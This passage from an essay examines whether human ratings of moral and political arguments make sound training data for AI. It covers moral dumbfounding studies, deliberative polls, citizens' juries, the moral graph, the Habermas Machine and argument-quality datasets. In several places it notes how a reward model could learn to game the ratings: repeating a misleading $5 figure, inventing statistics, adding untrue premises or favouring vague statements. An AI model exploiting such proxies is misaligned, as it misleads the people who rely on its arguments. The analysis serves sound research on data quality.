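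The researchers did not vary the features one at a time, so these averages are hard to interpret. Arguments that appealed to equality did best in the preliminary comparison, at $3.99 against $3.39, but there were only four of them. In the full analysis, this feature was among those that predicted donations less well. A reward model trained on the same data would also have trouble separating the features' effects, and it might well learn to predict donations 60 cents higher for arguments that use the word "equality".

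The most successful of the 90 arguments raised an average of $4.88. It opens with the promise that the next few paragraphs "will change you" and ends with the claim that a $5 donation can save a life by buying a mosquito net. Any given net might save a life, but Lindauer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $3,340 for the total cost of preventing one death from malaria, nearly 670 times as much. Only about 100 people read each argument, so the average could easily be off by 50 cents, and no one knows how much the claim about the net contributed to it. Still, a model that imitated this argument because it raised the most money would learn to repeat a $5 figure that is very misleading.

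Donations are also an imperfect measure of whether people accept an argument. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post noted that some people who kept the money may already give to charity or plan to. Someone could find an argument convincing and keep the $10, or find it weak and donate anyway.

### When people run out of reasons

Haidt doubts that reasons usually produce moral judgments. *Moral judgment as information processing* divides his social intuitionist model into the claim that intuitive or emotional responses directly guide moral judgments and the claim that reasoning follows the judgment. If both are right, a dataset of people's reasons would consist largely of justifications they made up afterwards.

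The best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which someone sticks to a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it. Around 2000, Haidt and two colleagues told about 30 students a story in which two siblings, Julie and Mark, have sex using contraception. An interviewer then argued against every reason the students gave for condemning them. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. The share who approved rose only from 20% to 32%, and many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

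Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students still had reasons but had stopped giving them. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story was from 0 to 100. On average, the undergraduates gave 25 to the claim that sex would not damage the siblings' relationship, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

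They then interviewed 28 more students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. These 21 picked reasons from a list and could add their own. The interviewer then told them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked for their reasons again. None changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. When asked directly, however, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume the act was harmless.

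In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Such a person would have to believe that the siblings caused no harm and that a harmless act cannot be wrong. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four had condemned the siblings. After an interview, only one held on to the judgment without being able to defend it.

Cillian McHugh and other psychologists think this goes too far. In *Reasons or rationalizations* they object to excluding everyone who endorses a reason, because endorsing a reason does not show that the judgment rests on it. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues say that about half of the exclusions under the 2015 criteria were wrong, compared with less than 10% under their own. They also tested 165 people in China, 181 in India and 264 mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. They counted people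 as dumbfounded only if they chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", and some people in all three samples did. Dumbfounding therefore probably exists but is less common than the first interviews suggested.

Someone collecting deliberation traces could mistake a transcript from the 2015 study for a good one, because in it a student gives reasons, hears an objection and withdraws them. A model trained on it would learn that "no harm occurred" defeats those reasons, including some that it doesn't answer. One of the reasons on the list was that the siblings *could* have been harmed. The fact that they weren't doesn't answer this, just as getting home safely doesn't answer an objection to drunk driving. Ten students had objected on principle, saying for instance that incest is inherently immoral, and seven of them also went on to say that they had no strong reason. They were being polite,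 but the transcript would make them appear to have changed their minds.

### Loyalty to a first answer

Most people in the interviews kept their verdict whatever they heard, which is common in less strange cases too. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave people moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing, participants read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both, and then chose again. Reasons against the choice changed more minds than reasons for it, but the effect was consistently small. The first choice predicted the final one much better than the reasons did, and people rated reasons on their own side more highly.

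The same group ran a larger version on political questions. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, asked 3,001 Americans about one of five issues, including fracking, drone strikes and animal testing. Each side had eight reasons, and participants rated how compelling each one was from 1 to 9. Of the 1,000 people who read both sides, 85 switched sides. Averaged over the two camps, those who didn't switch rated their own side's reasons about 1.8 points higher than the other side's.

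That gap need not be bias, since someone who cares a great deal about animals will oppose animal testing and, without inconsistency, find the reasons against it more compelling. The researchers tried to address this by looking at the 234 people who had read both sides, kept their position and said that no reasons had influenced their first choice. This group still preferred their own side's reasons by about 1.4 points, which makes it less likely that earlier deliberation explains the gap. But a gut reaction can come from the same values that make a reason seem compelling, and the researchers could not assign people their first opinions at random.

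People were more open to reasons about the gold standard, a monetary system that ties a currency's value to gold. Among those who read only reasons against their own position, support for it fell from 51% to 41%. Supporters and opponents were about equally numerous at the start, and both groups read opposing reasons, so the switches would have roughly cancelled out if people simply tended to give way. Readers must have found the reasons against the gold standard more persuasive than the reasons for it. Support for fracking moved by less than two points. The difference is probably because few people have a settled view of the gold standard. If so, a developer might get better ratings by choosing cases that raters have not made up their minds about.

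However, people sometimes change their moral judgments without responding to a reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Changes between the first two occasions generally did not last, and the people who changed were more likely to change again. Only a small share of the changes came from participants who said they had thought more about a case or discussed it with someone. If a researcher asks for a verdict before and after an argument, some of the changes would have happened without the argument.

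### Order, and the effect of asking for reasons

The order in which moral cases are presented affects experts as well. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public. Such cases often involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone intervenes. People who have just read about pushing a man in front of the trolley tend to be harsher about diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. Order affected all three groups by similar amounts and even influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, a pause for reflection did not reduce the effect, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the problem.

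A philosopher who endorses a principle because of the order in which they saw two examples could probably still defend it well. In a dataset, that defence would look just like one they would have given whichever example came first.

Asking people for reasons can change the judgment that a researcher wants to explain. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who were asked to think about reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, such as a rule against killing. The paper points out that thinking about reasons should make little difference on a view like Haidt's, which treats reasons as afterthoughts. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, extra time did not explain the increased sensitivity. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought of, so it is unclear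 whether the judgments got better. Verdicts from people who had to explain themselves may therefore differ from verdicts that people gave without explanation, and a developer who mixed the two would add another source of confusion.

### What careful collection can correct

Bias toward a prior view is probably the easiest effect to measure, because a developer can ask raters for their views before they read any arguments. Suppose people rate arguments about whether Tom should tell Maya that her novel is weak, and those who share an argument's conclusion rate it 1.8 points higher than those who reject it, as in the political experiment. Suppose also that a strong argument scores one point higher than a weak one, though that figure is a guess.

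| | Rater shares the conclusion | Rater rejects the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Weak argument | 6.0 | 4.2 |

If 80% of raters think Tom should tell her, a weak argument for telling averages 0.8 × 6.0 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 5.64, which is higher than the average for a strong argument for keeping quiet, 0.2 × 7.0 + 0.8 × 5.2 = 5.56. If the developer gives the two camps equal weight, weak arguments average 5.1 and strong ones 6.1, whichever side they support. The camps don't need to be the same size, as long as each has enough raters for a reliable average.

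Balancing doesn't work when almost everyone agrees. If 99% of people share a prejudice, there may be too few dissenters to balance them, and nobody may think to look. Balancing also treats all loyalty as error, so if one camp rates an argument highly because it understands the subject better, equal weights discard part of that knowledge.

Order and source are simple to handle. Showing arguments in random order keeps any one argument from always benefiting from its position, and comparing ratings across orders shows how large the effect is. But random order doesn't make an individual rater's judgment more stable, and the average over all orders isn't necessarily the right answer. Hiding the source matters most in politics. The 2019 paper reviews earlier research which found that people seek out and favour information that supports their own party's positions. But some arguments reveal their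 source through their vocabulary, and sometimes the source is relevant, as when a doctor reports what a treatment does.

The test suggested earlier for reward models, which weakens an argument's reasoning but keeps its style, can also measure how sensitive people are to an argument's strength if different raters see each version. Both versions might draw the same conclusion about Maya's salary, but the strong one would say that she will quit her job if Tom praises the book, while the weak one would say that she has had her job for six years. The test is expensive because it needs many raters. A developer needs about 400 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 per version for a difference of 0.1. Showing both versions to each rater would require fewer people, but it would make the flaw easier to spot than in ordinary reading.

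With only a few ratings per argument, a model has to learn from patterns across many arguments, and those will include patterns involving details such as mentions of children. Matched versions could help with this too, if a developer tested the same argument with and without the mention of children. But it isn't obvious whether a difference in ratings should count as an effect of presentation, because whether a disease kills children is a fact about the disease, and many people think a disease is worse if it does.

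The interviews about Julie and Mark suggest some easier precautions. A developer can ask raters whether they believe an argument's premises, separately from whether they can answer it. Having raters write their responses in private should reduce the pressure to give in to an interviewer. When raters give ratings before and after reading an argument, a comparison group can rate twice without reading anything in between, to measure how much opinions drift without a new reason.

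None of these measures deals with mistakes that raters on all sides share. A developer could randomise the order, hide the source and recruit equal numbers of generous and stingy readers, and they might still give the argument about the $5 mosquito net the highest rating. To catch the error, someone would have to look up the price of saving a life. Public ratings also can't settle which version of an argument is the weak one. That is fairly easy to decide when the flaw is a missing premise or a false number, but much harder when people disagree about how much weight a reason deserves, such as honesty against a friend's feelings.

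## Deliberative polls and citizen discussions as training data

The experiments described so far mostly gave people an argument to read alone and asked for their reaction soon afterwards. Deliberative polls offer much better conditions for judging arguments, because participants get balanced information, question experts, and have long discussions with people who disagree with them. If people can tell good reasons from bad ones at all, they should be able to do it under these conditions. A developer might therefore want to train a model on the views participants reach, or on records of how they reached them.

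### How a deliberative poll works

America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, is one of the best documented examples. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*. A research organisation recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters from around the country. Before seeing any material, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) in a first survey. A control group of 844 people took essentially the same surveys but did not attend.

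The participants then received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked it for balance. In Dallas the organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, each with a moderator who raised the arguments on both sides and did not reveal their own opinion. Each group also agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed. Group discussions and expert panels alternated all weekend in 90-minute sessions. At the end everyone took the survey again in private. The groups never voted or tried to reach a consensus, so nobody had to announce a final position.

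Many participants changed their minds, even on proposals that had sharply divided the parties:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn child a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

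Opinions in the control group hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised, and the parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of these. Republicans became more sympathetic to refugees, while Democrats worried about the cost of new programmes. Because opinion moved in both political directions, it is hard to argue that the organisers pushed everyone towards one party.

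PolicyEd, an educational website, notes that participants ultimately went back to their old views, though they remained more engaged in civic life. The weekend may have led them to better judgments that they lost after returning to ordinary life, or it may have only changed their mood for a while. A developer who trains on the second survey is assuming that the judgments were better.

More recently, in November 2025, Meta, which sells AI glasses, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) polled 319 Americans before and after an online discussion of what such glasses should do. Opposition to glasses that record on their own initiative rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Some of this increase came from people who had started without an opinion, since "don't know" answers fell from 13.3% to 3.9%. But average support for such recording also fell, from 3.1 to 2.4 on a 0 to 10 scale. Support for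 letting schools and workplaces set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%.

This poll provides weaker evidence than America in One Room. The lab also surveyed a control group, but its report compares the two groups only before the event, so some of the changes might have happened without it. Participants learned definitions better than they learned how the technology works. The share who could pick an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, while the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. Software moderated the discussions, and 20% of participants agreed that it had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. In Dallas, more than 90% strongly disagreed with a similar statement about their human moderator.

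Discussions can also bring out conditions that a yes-or-no survey would miss. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another forum that month, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. They were wary of agents that handle medical or financial matters, but became more open to them if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. A model that learned this condition could apply it to tasks the participants never discussed.

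### Information, discussion and better arguments

To collect useful deliberation traces, a developer needs to know which part of the process changes people's minds. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied this in a citizens' jury, a smaller forum where one or two dozen people hear witnesses, discuss the issue and reach a joint conclusion. Twelve jurors in Far North Queensland, Australia, considered the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. As Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, the jurors' views changed far more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much deliberation happens in people's heads, as they imagine other points of view and prepare to justify their own.

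Thompson and colleagues then ran three juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 jurors in all, and surveyed them at four points. On a scale from −12 to 12, average support for wind power fell from 2.6 to −0.5 on the day of evidence. It stayed there during a break of two or three weeks, then fell to −1.3 on the day of discussion. About four fifths of the drop came before the formal discussion.

Other studies suggest that discussion contributes to changes in opinion. Fishkin and colleagues report that people who received only the information in earlier deliberative polls changed their opinions little or not at all. In a 2011 Irish forum, people who received the same information packs as the participants but never met to discuss them also changed their opinions less than the participants did.

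The two sets of results may be compatible, because the jurors did much more than read. In Scotland they heard witnesses for and against wind farms, worked in groups to choose questions, and put those questions to the witnesses. They also knew they would have to discuss the issue later. Questioning people who disagree may have a large effect even though reading alone seems to have little. If so, a developer who recorded only the final discussion would miss the part where most jurors changed their minds.

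None of this shows that the better arguments won. The best evidence in Thompson and colleagues' review comes from a study by Kevin Esterling and others, who randomly assigned 2,793 people to tables of about eight in 19 American town halls. Arguments changed people's opinions, and groups drifting towards their shared ideology did not fully explain the change. Opinions were most likely to change at tables where people thought the discussion was well informed. But people can think a discussion is well informed when it isn't, and the study did not separate the effects of information and discussion. Another study, of a deliberative poll, found no reliable predictor of who would change their mind, and learning more facts made no difference.

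Local circumstances may also have mattered. The Scottish juries had the same format and mostly the same witnesses, but the jury in Helensburgh, near a proposed wind farm, ended at −8.2 on the wind power scale, while the one in Aberfeldy, near an existing wind farm, ended at 2.3. The Helensburgh jury had also started lower, at 0.4 compared with 4.3 in Aberfeldy, and the juries were too small to separate the effect of place from the effect of who attended. Whatever the cause, a model trained on one jury's conclusions would give quite different advice from a model trained on the other's.

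### When discussion makes people more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which he calls the law of group polarisation. He thinks this happens partly because the group hears more arguments for the majority's side. If eight of ten people think Tom should tell Maya the truth about her novel, and each person offers two arguments for their side, the group hears 16 arguments for telling her and four against. Even someone who weighs every argument fairly will then probably move towards telling. The other cause he gives is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their views to fit in.

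A deliberative poll is designed to counter both causes. The briefing and the moderator supply arguments the group might not produce itself, and private surveys reduce the pressure to conform. In Dallas, people who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 polarised proposals. Part of this movement would happen by chance, because someone at the end of a scale can only move one way, but it was significantly larger than in the control group on every proposal. Thompson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which groups with a facilitator avoided the polarisation that occurred in groups without one.

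Moderation and balance therefore seem to prevent the effect Sunstein describes, at least in the short run, but people can still come to hold stronger positions. Among Democrats, opposition to admitting fewer refugees rose from 58% to 75% over the weekend, and Republicans moved in the same direction. Both parties may have responded to good arguments, or to something else they all experienced there.

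Balancing a briefing also gives its writers a lot of influence, because they decide which arguments count as the strongest and which proposals deserve discussion. Equal space for both sides is reasonable when the arguments are about equally good, but it can make a weak case look stronger than it is. If a developer used the same briefing for every group, a mistake in it would affect all the data.

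Some researchers already use deliberative polls as a standard for models. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading language models. They compared the resulting opinion changes with those in earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room, and found a positive correlation. This is reassuring because a model that manipulated people at random, or always towards its own politics, would probably not produce this correlation. However, the comparison covers only the changes in opinion, so it could miss a model that used slogans to move people in the same direction as a careful discussion would.

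As training data, a poll's two surveys amount to verdict labels from before and after the discussion. People gave their reasons in the discussion itself, but the surveys do not link any particular remark to a change of mind. America in One Room produced up to 24,600 pairs of ratings, but from only about 40 discussion groups. Two measures could extract more from a discussion.

### Scoring what people say

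Trained readers use the Discourse Quality Index to score one speech at a time on six dimensions. The index draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons that others could accept. Scoring is slow and expensive, which limits most studies to a few thousand speeches.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) tested whether models could score three of the dimensions. The first is the level of justification. "We must ban facial recognition in public spaces" scores 0 because it gives no reason, and adding "because it is wrong" raises the score to 1. A recognisable argument with a clear premise scores 2, and one with several explicitly linked premises scores 3. The second is respect for social groups, where insults score 0 and affirming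 a group's dignity scores 2. The third is counterarguments, where ignoring the other side scores 0, mentioning its view but dismissing it scores 1, and answering its reasons scores 2.

Two trained people and a set of four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 200 speeches from debates on public safety in the British House of Commons. Liu, who was one of the two people, measured agreement with a statistic on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

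| Dimension | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between the models and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The models agreed with Liu almost as consistently as the second person did. Agreement was weakest on counterarguments, the dimension that best distinguishes people who have dealt with an objection from those who have only mentioned it. Liu suspects the wording of the scoring guide is more to blame than the models, since the two people disagreed just as often there.

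Using these scores as a training reward could discourage bare slogans, but they measure the form of an argument. "Every novel Tom dislikes fails, Tom dislikes Maya's novel, and so hers will fail" has linked premises and would score well on justification, even though the first premise is absurd. A model rewarded for high scores would learn to add premises and mention objections, but not necessarily to make the premises true. An earlier system, AQuA, has another problem because it merges 20 indicators into a single score, which lets a speaker offset weakness on one with strength on another.

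### Comparing agreement on reasons with agreement on conclusions

The Deliberative Reason Index, presented in *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023), is based on the views of the whole group rather than on individual speeches. Each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements about an issue from most agree to most disagree, then ranks a handful of policy options. The statements are called considerations because they include values and beliefs about the facts as well as reasons. Any two people should agree about policy to a similar degree as they agree on the considerations.

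Suppose Alice, Ben and Chloe rank four considerations in Tom's case. Alice puts the risk to Maya's salary first, then Maya's trust in Tom, then the chance that Tom is wrong about the book, then the hurt of bad news. Ben swaps the first two and otherwise agrees with Alice. Chloe reverses Alice's order. They also rank three options: tell Maya the truth, send her to a professional reader, or praise the book. Alice ranks them in that order, while Ben and Chloe both rank them in reverse.

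A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for opposite orders. The formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between the two people's ranks for an item. Alice and Ben differ by one place on two of the four considerations, so their correlation on the considerations is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Their correlation on the options for what Tom should do is −1, which is 1.8 lower.

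During the discussion, Ben notices that he cares about almost the same things as Alice and wants the opposite outcome. He switches to her ranking of the options:

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options, before | Gap before | Agreement on options, after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Ben | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Alice and Chloe | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
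| Ben and Chloe | −0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 1.2 | | 0.13 |

The group is no closer to consensus, since two people agreed before and two agree now, but its conclusions fit its considerations much better. Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair on a graph of the two correlations and measure its distance from the diagonal, where the correlations are equal. This distance is the difference between the correlations divided by √2. A smaller average distance gives a higher index, and a group that answered at random would score about zero.

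The Queensland jury's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before the discussion, its members had agreed on many considerations but not on what to do about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues think this was partly because campaigners on both sides had spread misleading claims. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied. In a Swedish study, it rose substantially in two groups that held discussions but not in a control group. Across all the forums, the most helpful feature was preparation in which participants got to know one another and worked out their own rules for the discussion.

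This comes closer than a pair of surveys to measuring whether people have thought an issue through. Simple conformity also doesn't raise the score, because people who adopt the majority's conclusion without its reasons lower it. But Ben could have raised it by keeping his preference for praising the book and adopting Chloe's ranking of the considerations to match. Every gap would then be zero, which is slightly better than the result of his honest change of mind. If Haidt is right that reasoning usually follows judgment, some of the measured gains could come from people adjusting their considerations to fit their preferences. Checking which of the two each person changed could help a developer detect this.

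The index also doesn't measure whether the considerations are true. If all 12 jurors had voted to pave the road because they wrongly believed this would protect the coral reef, they would have scored very well. Because the index describes relations within a group, it cannot identify which argument helped. A developer could use it to choose which discussions to train on, but would need other data to decide what a model should learn from them. *Triage against the Machine*, from the Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau, uses the index to test how well language models can imitate human deliberation.

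### The moral graph

Other projects set out to produce data for models. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) replace the group discussion with a chatbot interview. The chatbot asks what a person thinks is important in answering a particular question, and the result is a values card, a short description of what to pay attention to.

They define a value as a criterion that someone uses in making a choice and cares about for its own sake. If you are picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, you want it to be open and to be a good place for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion is a value. In one of their test questions, an imagined Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. Some participants wanted the model to help her make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Others wanted it to help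 her find people with more life experience. One answer could respect both of these values, whereas "pro-choice" and "follow the religious leader" are hard to combine.

Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that context. Each judgment adds a link from the less wise card to the wiser one, and together the links form the moral graph. In Tom's case, one card might be about protecting Maya's confidence and another about helping her make an informed decision. If most participants thought the second was wiser for someone about to quit her job, a model would prioritize it in that situation. It might not for someone who writes only for fun, because each link applies to a particular context.

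Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not chosen their value as the wisest. Many said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. On the abortion question, values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves often ranked highest, although nobody had told participants whom to treat as an expert.

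The last result is the most interesting because it suggests that people can recognise relevant experience in what someone says. The other figures measure satisfaction, but people may feel well represented by a process that reaches poor conclusions, and a card may win because it sounds wise. The graph records more than a verdict label does, since it includes the context and the step from one value to another. It leaves out why a person found the second value wiser and what they would say to someone who disagreed. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on the graph for later work, so their experiment cannot show whether such a model would give better advice.

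### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind trained models on data from people who were trying to reach agreement. Its Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), takes the place of a human mediator. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model, a reward model, uses each member's written opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to select one statement. The members criticise that statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

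More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after they used the machine. People who exchanged opinions without a mediator did not converge in this way.

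The written criticisms are valuable as training data because they show what was wrong with a draft and how a revision dealt with it. Few other datasets pair an objection with a response that the objector then evaluates. But the reward model learns only which statements people will endorse, not whether a criticism was correct, and the system cannot check facts.

Predicted endorsement can also favour vague statements. "A good friend is both honest and kind" would probably satisfy Alice, Ben and Chloe, but it would not help Tom decide what to tell Maya. A developer could guard against this by asking group members what each statement implies for a specific case, and counting their agreement only if they give the same answer.

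## Large collections of arguments rated by the public

Deliberative forums produce careful records of a small number of discussions. Debate websites and Reddit threads contain far more arguments, but a developer first has to find them in the text. Argument mining software does this by identifying claims, the reasons people offer, and which claims each reason supports or attacks.

Suppose someone posts Tom's question online and gets the reply "Tell her. She's about to quit her job over this." An argument mining program would label the first sentence as a claim and the second as a reason for it. If another user answers "You're not an editor, so you could be wrong about the book", the program would record an objection. A developer could collect many separate reasons and objections by running the program on thousands of threads. But Habernal and Gurevych (2016) pointed out in *Which argument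 is more convincing?* that knowing an argument's structure isn't enough to know how good it is, and researchers have used the public's judgments to measure quality.

### Three ways to score an argument

Habernal and Gurevych took short arguments from two debate websites, on 16 questions such as whether schools should make physical education mandatory. They made 16,927 pairs, each with two arguments on the same side of the same question. Five paid workers read each pair, chose the more convincing argument or called it a tie, and wrote a sentence explaining their choice. The researchers told them to be objective and not to judge the truth of the proposition.

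A program then estimated how reliable each worker was and used these estimates to pick the most likely label for each pair. To rank the arguments on a topic, the researchers drew an arrow from the more convincing argument in each pair to the less convincing one. They then ran PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. Each arrow leading to an argument represents a comparison it lost, so the most convincing arguments have the lowest PageRank.

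IBM built a larger collection and asked raters a different question. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes 30,497 arguments, written by 280 people, for and against 71 proposals such as abolishing capital punishment. Ten people read each argument and, setting aside their own opinion, answered yes or no when asked if they would recommend that a friend use it "as is" in a speech on that side.

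The researchers turned these answers into a score between 0 and 1, giving more weight to reliable annotators. An annotator's reliability is their average agreement with other annotators, corrected for chance. An argument's score is the total reliability of those who said yes divided by the total reliability of everyone who rated it. If four annotators have reliabilities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and only the first two say yes, the score is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, while a simple count would give 0.50. This weighting reduces the influence of careless annotators, but also that of a careful annotator who often notices flaws that others miss.

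The annotators' average reliability in judging argument quality was only 0.12, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It was 0.83 on the easier question of whether an argument was for or against the proposal, so they were evidently reading the arguments but disagreed about how good they were. When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten ratings into two sets of five, the scores from the two sets had a correlation of 0.42.

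The third collection, from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, shows which arguments changed someone's mind. A user posts an opinion they are willing to reconsider, with at least 500 characters of reasoning, and others argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why. The forum started in 2013 and had more than 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected about 20,600 of the forum's discussions and recorded which replies had earned a delta from the original poster.

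A delta has some advantages over a paid worker's rating, because it comes from someone who cared enough about the question to write about it, and the accompanying explanation is a small deliberation trace. But the poster is the only judge, and a delta can mean several things. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes complete reversals from revised opinions and from concessions that the other side has a good point. Recent work, including *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, still uses the threads that Tan and colleagues collected. A model trained on those threads would learn what persuaded Reddit users between 2013 and 2015.

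### What predicts a high score

The workers who compared pairs of arguments usually said they preferred the one with more substance. Habernal and Gurevych, in *What makes a convincing argument?*, analysed 26,000 of the written explanations and labelled 9,111 pairs with the reasons people gave. Other researchers later examined 736 of these pairs, and in 536 the reasons given included more details, facts or examples, or better or deeper reasoning.

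However, the workers did not check the facts. One argument for physical education claimed, without a source, that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from a lack of physical activity. Four of the five workers preferred it to the other argument, an insulting remark about rich children. One explained that it "uses statistics, and doesn't make assumptions". Only one worker complained that neither argument cited evidence. Preferring the first argument was reasonable given the alternative, but a model trained on such choices could learn that inventing a number helps.

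A model trained on the workers' choices could also learn to write longer arguments. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017) found in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge* that a rule that always picked the longer argument matched the workers' choice 77.3% of the time. Habernal and Gurevych's two models scored 78% and 76%. Potash and colleagues reached 82.5% with a model that added up numerical representations of an argument's words, so it would give the same score to "Tom should tell Maya because she trusts him" and to the same words in a random order.

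People may rate longer arguments higher because length fools them, or because a longer argument usually has room for more reasons. The data cannot separate the two explanations, and a reward model could learn to predict the ratings without separating them. IBM reduced the problem by limiting arguments to between 35 and 210 characters. Length then correlated with the score at only about 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for the predictions of IBM's best model.

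Wording still mattered in IBM's collection. The argument that racial profiling "unfairly targets minorities and the poor" got the maximum score of 1, while an argument that student loans help people "reach excelent education" got 0.05. The second argument is also weaker, because it mostly restates the proposal, but annotators had to judge whether to recommend the sentence "as is", which gave them a reason to penalise the spelling mistake.

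On ChangeMyView, Tan and colleagues compared similar replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta. A model based on how the reply's wording related to the original post identified the successful reply 65.1% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a model based only on the words in the reply. The strongest sign of success was using different words from the post. Successful replies were also more likely to link to evidence and less likely to use very intense language. Different wording can reflect content as well as style, since someone who raises a consideration the poster had overlooked will naturally use new words.

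In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early replies also did better among people taking part for the first time. Some back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but challengers who replied five times almost never won a delta.

Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these patterns are causal, and the effect of order may arise because later replies repeat earlier ones. If the second reply changes Tom's mind by pointing out that Maya is about to quit her job, the tenth can't change it again by repeating the point. A dataset that treats every reply as a separate example would record the same argument once as a success and once as a failure. A developer would need to include the earlier replies to make sense of either label.

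Readers' prior beliefs matter too. *The role of pragmatic and discourse context in determining argument impact* (Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie, 2019) cites research showing that persuasion depends on an argument's source, audience and context as well as its language. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) describes an earlier study in which people's personalities and prior positions affected how persuasive they found an argument. Even with that information, the earlier study's researchers could not predict changes of belief very accurately.

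Habernal and Gurevych's method is probably the best of the three at keeping readers' opinions out of their judgments, because both arguments in a pair support the same conclusion, so a reader who likes the conclusion has no reason to favour either. IBM asks annotators to set their opinions aside, which they may not manage. ChangeMyView does record the poster's prior opinion, but only the poster is judging, so a developer can't average over people on both sides.

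### Separating logic from persuasion

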